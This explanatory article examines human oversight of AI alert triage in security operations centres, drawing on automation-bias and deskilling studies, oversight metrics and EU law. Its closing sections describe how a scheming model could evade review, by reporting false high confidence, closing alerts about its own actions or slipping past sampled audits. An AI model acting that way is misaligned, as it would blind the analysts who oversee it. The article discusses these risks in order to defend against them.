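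Knowing that a model found nothing can make this worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the readers' misses resemble those of the phishing analysts, who overlooked attacks that the agent had cleared.

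The galaxy experiment found a different effect. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to classify galaxies as smooth or not smooth, and varied how many of the 150 images were smooth:

| Share of images that were smooth | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on the others | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 50% | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 10% | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

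(The two approximate figures are calculated from the others in their rows.) People did worse on the common kind and better on the rare one. When 90% of the galaxies were smooth, they called only about 57% of them smooth, as if they expected a more even split. Their ability to tell the two kinds apart, measured by d′, was similar in all three groups, at about 1.2 to 1.4, so the mix of cases mainly changed which answer they favoured.

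In a SOC, the same habit would lead analysts to raise false alarms when most of the queue was harmless and to miss attacks when most of it was threats. Missed attacks are a real concern when analysts see only the alerts a good model has flagged. Telling analysts roughly how many threats to expect might help. Pesenti and colleagues suggest something similar but didn't test it. Their participants were members of the public who got no feedback on their answers, and a clear image of one galaxy requires little searching. An audit of closed alerts, with very few threats hidden in long logs, is closer to the experiments in which people missed rare targets.

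### Do people lose skills they stop using?

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. AI software marks suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

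In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they carried out without it. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

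The study doesn't prove that the software caused the drop. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors may have been busier, and the patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Detection with the software on was 25.3%, also below the earlier 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. Lost skill alone wouldn't easily explain lower detection when the AI was helping. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

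*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
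|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group's results after the AI was gone differed significantly from its results before. But the margin of error for experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The studies also measured different situations, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection didn't decline, though doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons.

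Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded to the Polish study in a letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that doctors may simply shift their attention to other parts of the job when software takes over one part. They consider this dangerous only if nobody keeps the skills needed when the software fails or misleads. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and measuring performance separately with and without it. In their reply, the Polish researchers called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

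This evidence comes from doctors, and letting a model close alerts changes a SOC analyst's job more than colonoscopy software changes a doctor's. The doctors still examined every patient themselves, whereas analysts would stop handling most routine alerts. Junior analysts would also lose the cases they learn from. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance by doctors who had trained with AI, but the study covered only six doctors, and the AI assisted trainees' own examinations rather than taking cases away from them.

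In blind audits, analysts judge alerts without seeing the model's verdict, so the audits can both give them practice and measure their unaided recall. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that recall from 80% to 70%, a team would need about 290 planted or known threats in each period. At 50 a month across the whole team, each measurement would take about six months.

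## When does the person's part amount to meaningful oversight?

A person provides meaningful oversight when they have the information, skill, time and authority to notice a wrong decision and change it. Analysts who approve every alert may have too little time to use their authority, and auditors with plenty of time may see only a few of the decisions. A team can check this by measuring how often its people catch planted errors, how often their changes are right and how long they spend on each case, and by checking whether they can stop or undo what the model has done.

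### Measuring oversight

Reviewers' approval rate is the easiest figure to collect, but by itself it is little evidence that they are checking the model's answers. If the model is right 99% of the time, an attentive reviewer approves about 99% of its answers, and a reviewer who never looks approves all of them. Planting known errors among the answers helps tell these reviewers apart, because an attentive reviewer catches most of the errors and one who never looks catches none.

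A reviewer raises accuracy only if more than half of their changes are right. But a reviewer who makes a single obvious correction in a thousand cases has a perfect score, so the share of changes that are right is useful only alongside the catch rate.

The time a person spends on each case limits how much they can check. The competitors in the capture-the-flag event who typically sent back a command's output within 23 seconds can't have examined much of it. Spending longer doesn't prove that a check was careful, though.

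Whether a person can reverse a decision depends on what the model did. Reopening a wrongly closed alert takes one click, but the intruder keeps whatever they copied in the meantime. An analyst can unblock an account in minutes but can't restore a laptop's files after the model has wiped them, unless there is a backup. A team can test how quickly it reverses mistakes by running a drill in which the model wrongly disconnects a test server, and timing how long the analyst on duty takes to notice, find someone with permission and reconnect it. Full review has an advantage here because the person decides before the model acts. For actions that nobody can undo, that may justify checking every case, even if the checks don't improve accuracy on average.

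### Approving everything or auditing a little

A catch rate covers only the errors that reach a person, and the designs differ greatly in how many do. For a whole system,

share of errors caught = share that a person sees × share of those that the person catches

Suppose the team has 150 hours of analyst time for the queue of 10,000 alerts, in which the model flags 300 and wrongly closes 10 threats. Full review would leave 54 seconds per alert, and analysts working that fast might end up approving everything. With AI-first triage, they could spend ten minutes on each of the 300 flagged alerts and on each of 600 closed ones picked at random. Mixing the two groups would keep the audit blind.

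| | Missed threats a person sees | Share of those caught | Share caught overall | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review, everything approved | 100% | 0% | 0% | 150 |
| AI-first triage with a blind audit | 6% | 83% | 5% | 150 |
| Full review, ten minutes per alert | 100% | 54% | 54% | 1,667 |
| Second opinion on every alert, two analysts to overrule | 100% | 64% | 64% | 1,821 |

In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts caught 83% of planted misses when they couldn't see the agent's verdict and 54% when they could. Real misses are probably harder to catch. The 64% figure is correct if two analysts each catch 80% of threats and make their mistakes independently.

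The audit does better than approving everything, even though people look at only 6% of the closed alerts. It has about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the ten missed threats, which would alert the team to a problem with the model. Approving everything finds none. But the audit catches only about 5% of missed threats on average. Hurried reviewers could do better than that, though they would also raise some false alarms. Planting errors in the queue would show whether a team's reviewers do.

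With confidence routing and learned deferral, the number of errors people can catch depends on how many are in the cases the system passes to them. In DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, 47% of the model's errors were in the low-confidence sentences, and single raters without AI help corrected 61.5% of those. So people caught about 29% of all errors by reading 15% of the sentences. Nobody looks at the cases that a deferral rule leaves to the model, so a team that uses deferral also needs to audit those cases.

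### Right answers without good reasons

An analyst can also reach the right verdict without understanding the alert. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking region of Europe. The analysts judged six cases from real alarms in their own SOC, using their usual tools but no AI. They had 30 minutes, about five per case, to decide whether each alarm was true or false and explain why in writing.

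The analysts classified 60 of 72 cases correctly (83%), but gave a correct classification with a valid reason in only 22 (31%). The paper's abstract puts the share of accurate explanations at 39%, counting only correct classifications that came with an explanation. In one case, a firewall rule allowed some unusual traffic from software developers. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one could explain why. Some said afterwards that the activity had just seemed normal.

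The analysts' 83% accuracy is less impressive than it seems, because four of the six cases were false alarms and dismissing every case would have scored 67%. On the two true alarms, the analysts were right 19 times out of 24. The researchers also scored one case as a false alarm but describe it in a footnote as a true one. If the footnote is right, the analysts' accuracy falls to 75%.

A reviewer who goes by what seems normal will probably approve a model's report that seems normal. Analysts complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the database of the organisation's machines. Giving reviewers access to the evidence is therefore not enough if they can't find the relevant part in time. Neither experience nor confidence reliably indicated who could explain their decisions. A participant with more than ten years in IT gave one of the weakest explanations,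 and one of the three lowest scorers finished in 18 minutes and was highly confident.

But the low score for explanations doesn't prove that the analysts were guessing. They had little time and no reward for doing well, and Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some may have known the reason but expressed it badly. An analyst who can't explain a correct hunch can still provide a useful second opinion, so the catch rate on planted errors is a better test of oversight. Written reasons help mainly to show what an analyst misunderstood. Analysts should write them before seeing the model's report, because reasons copied from it wouldn't show this. Even without an AI to copy from, some participants just repeated the alert's name or pasted in the monitoring software's output.

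There is even less evidence on oversight of longer investigations. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of AI for investigating cyber threats and gathering intelligence from public sources. It recommends that models collect and sort material while analysts remain responsible for verifying it, reporting on it and supporting decisions. But it found that evaluations by human analysts were largely absent, and that verification and decision support were among the least studied parts of the work. Researchers had tested AI agents only in conditions where nobody was trying to mislead them. The recommendation is a reasonable precaution, but the studies don't show that analysts would verify the models' work well.

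Palmieri and colleagues also describe two tests that give opposite impressions of how models compare with people. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 91.25% on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, while human experts averaged 72.24%. In a test based on a real analyst's workflow, no model met analysts' standards for describing complex attackers or writing reports. Newer models may do better, but a team that relied on multiple-choice tests could give a model work that its people still do better.

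### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which are mainly those intended for uses that the Act considers a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the relevant text as of 27 July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

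- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- interpret its output correctly
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias
- disregard, override or reverse its output "in any particular situation"
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

This largely overlaps with the measures above, but the article sets no minimum for how many errors a person must catch or how much time they must have for each case.

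Awareness also does little to prevent over-reliance, since the phishing analysts overlooked planted misses despite knowing roughly how often the agent was wrong. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. In a SOC, the provider can warn analysts about over-reliance, but the employer decides how many alerts they have to clear in an hour.

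None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

Ordinary alert triage probably won't count as high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply. But according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems used only for cybersecurity. Addleshaw Goddard says the test is whether the system directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm. The category would therefore probably cover a model that shuts valves to prevent a burst main, but not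 one that looks for intruders in a water company's network.

Two other kinds of security tool may still be high-risk. The first is AI that protects a regulated product, such as a machine, against cyberattack. Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) reports that the guidelines name cybersecurity systems as potentially covered by the product safety rules. The second is software that looks for employees who might steal data, because the Act's list includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate people's behaviour at work.

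A provider can't avoid these rules by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement has no effect on whether a listed use is high-risk. An exemption covers systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people, as software that scores employees for suspicious behaviour might. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

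Auditing a sample could be part of lawful oversight. Among high-risk systems, Article 14 requires people to confirm each result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police and border uses. The article also allows oversight to vary with the risk and with how independently the system acts. These provisions suggest that people don't have to check every case. But an audit would not be enough by itself, because people must also be able to override decisions outside the sample and stop the system. Courts have yet to test this reading.

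The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already applies, and it is stricter about decisions that affect individuals. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

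This rule still applies to a decision when human involvement is only token. Guidance from European data-protection authorities requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

Dismissing an employee or permanently closing a customer's account because a model suspects fraud could significantly affect that person's rights, whereas closing an alert about a server seldom affects anyone's rights significantly. If people audited only a sample of those decisions, the rest would still be solely automated, and having an analyst approve them all without reading them would hardly change that. An organisation would need either to have a person actually decide each case or to rely on one of the exceptions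 and apply its safeguards.

### The case for removing people from the loop

The dispute over whether people should check a stronger model at all has been most public in medicine. In the August 2026 JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best in Medical Care?*, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla expect doctors to make a superior AI worse by correcting it. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the four argue generative AI already equals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work by 2030.

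Two of the four have a financial interest in the outcome. According to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist and Neal Khosla is chief executive of a health technology company. The newsletter Fitt Insider identifies that company as Curai Health and Vinod Khosla as a backer of OpenAI. Their financial interest is a reason to look closely at the evidence, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

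The physician Robert Wachter accepts that AI often beats doctors when somebody has already selected the relevant facts, and that doctors may then get in the way. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, published a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who cite a study of 461 real patient visits. An AI questioned patients online and recommended treatments. Doctors then saw the patients and had access to the AI's recommendations, but their own were worse. Emanuel and Baker-Butler don't say whether the doctors read the AI's advice, so the study may show only that the doctors were worse than the AI.

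Emanuel and Baker-Butler also compare doctors in the loop to drivers in cars with automatic safety features, which they say kill 70% more people than self-driving cars would. The argument is weaker for security. Car crashes are hard to miss, so researchers can compare the death rates of human and automated drivers, but when a model wrongly closes an alert, the intruder tries to stay unnoticed. If a SOC removed its auditors as well as its reviewers, it would lose its main evidence that the model was still better than its analysts.

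The essay's argument applies to routine security checks. In Bono's trial, for example, analysts dismissed emails that had been correctly flagged. But the essay compares AI alone with people who correct its answers. Auditing a sample of decisions and keeping the ability to switch the model off don't require a person to second-guess every one, so the essay gives no reason to abandon either.

### Reasons other than accuracy

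The American Medical Association (AMA), which also has an interest in the outcome because it represents doctors, insists that physicians must stay in the loop. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine, and asked whether people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. The AMA's framework for the profession lists human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology among a physician's enduring duties.

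Little of this applies to sorting alerts, which involves reading log files rather than dealing with people. It applies better to what happens afterwards, when someone has to tell a hospital that its records system must go offline, or ask an employee about a suspicious download. A SOC can keep people for those jobs without having them approve every closed alert.

Under a later AMA framework, agentic AI systems, which carry out tasks on their own, must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*). A SOC could adopt the same standard. For example, it could let a model close common alerts once audits had shown an acceptable miss rate, but require a person's approval for rare kinds of attack or for wiping a machine until there was similar evidence for those.

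Jain and colleagues at DeepMind expect people to remain necessary even if AI becomes better at judging AI's work. One reason is that people and models have different weaknesses, so a team of both may be harder to fool than either alone. This reasoning fits security well, since attackers look for inputs that deceive a particular model. But attackers also deceive people, as phishing shows, and a person adds protection only against tricks they can see through.

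Jain and colleagues also point out that people are right by definition about what they want, and that their values keep changing. Questions about what people want include how much monitoring employees should have to accept and how many false alarms are worth tolerating to stop one attack, but not whether a file contains malware. People can settle these questions when they set the model's thresholds and permissions, and revisit them as circumstances change, without judging every alert.

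The third reason is that advanced models might scheme and sabotage the work of judging, so people shouldn't fully trust their output until there are better ways to supervise them. People can sabotage work too, but institutions have long experience of guarding against that. High average accuracy doesn't remove the risk, because a model could be right in almost every case and still conceal the one that mattered. The risk is especially relevant to a SOC, where the model may be able to close alerts about its own actions or another AI agent's.

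Confidence routing gives almost no protection against such a model, which could keep an alert away from people by reporting high confidence. AI-first triage with closing has the same weakness. In a random audit, the model doesn't choose what people see, but the audit in the table above would still miss a single deliberate wrong closure about 95% of the time. A SOC that takes this risk seriously should send all alerts about its AI systems to people and keep the original logs where the model can't alter them. The stop control should also be out of the model's reach.

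Article 14 requires people to be able to notice when something has gone wrong and step in. It doesn't require them to raise the system's average accuracy, although Jain and colleagues describe complementarity as a requirement for effective oversight under the article and see little reason to keep people in most decisions without it. An auditor who adds nothing to accuracy in a normal month could still discover that the model has started closing alerts about a new kind of attack, and switch off automatic closing before the model misses more.
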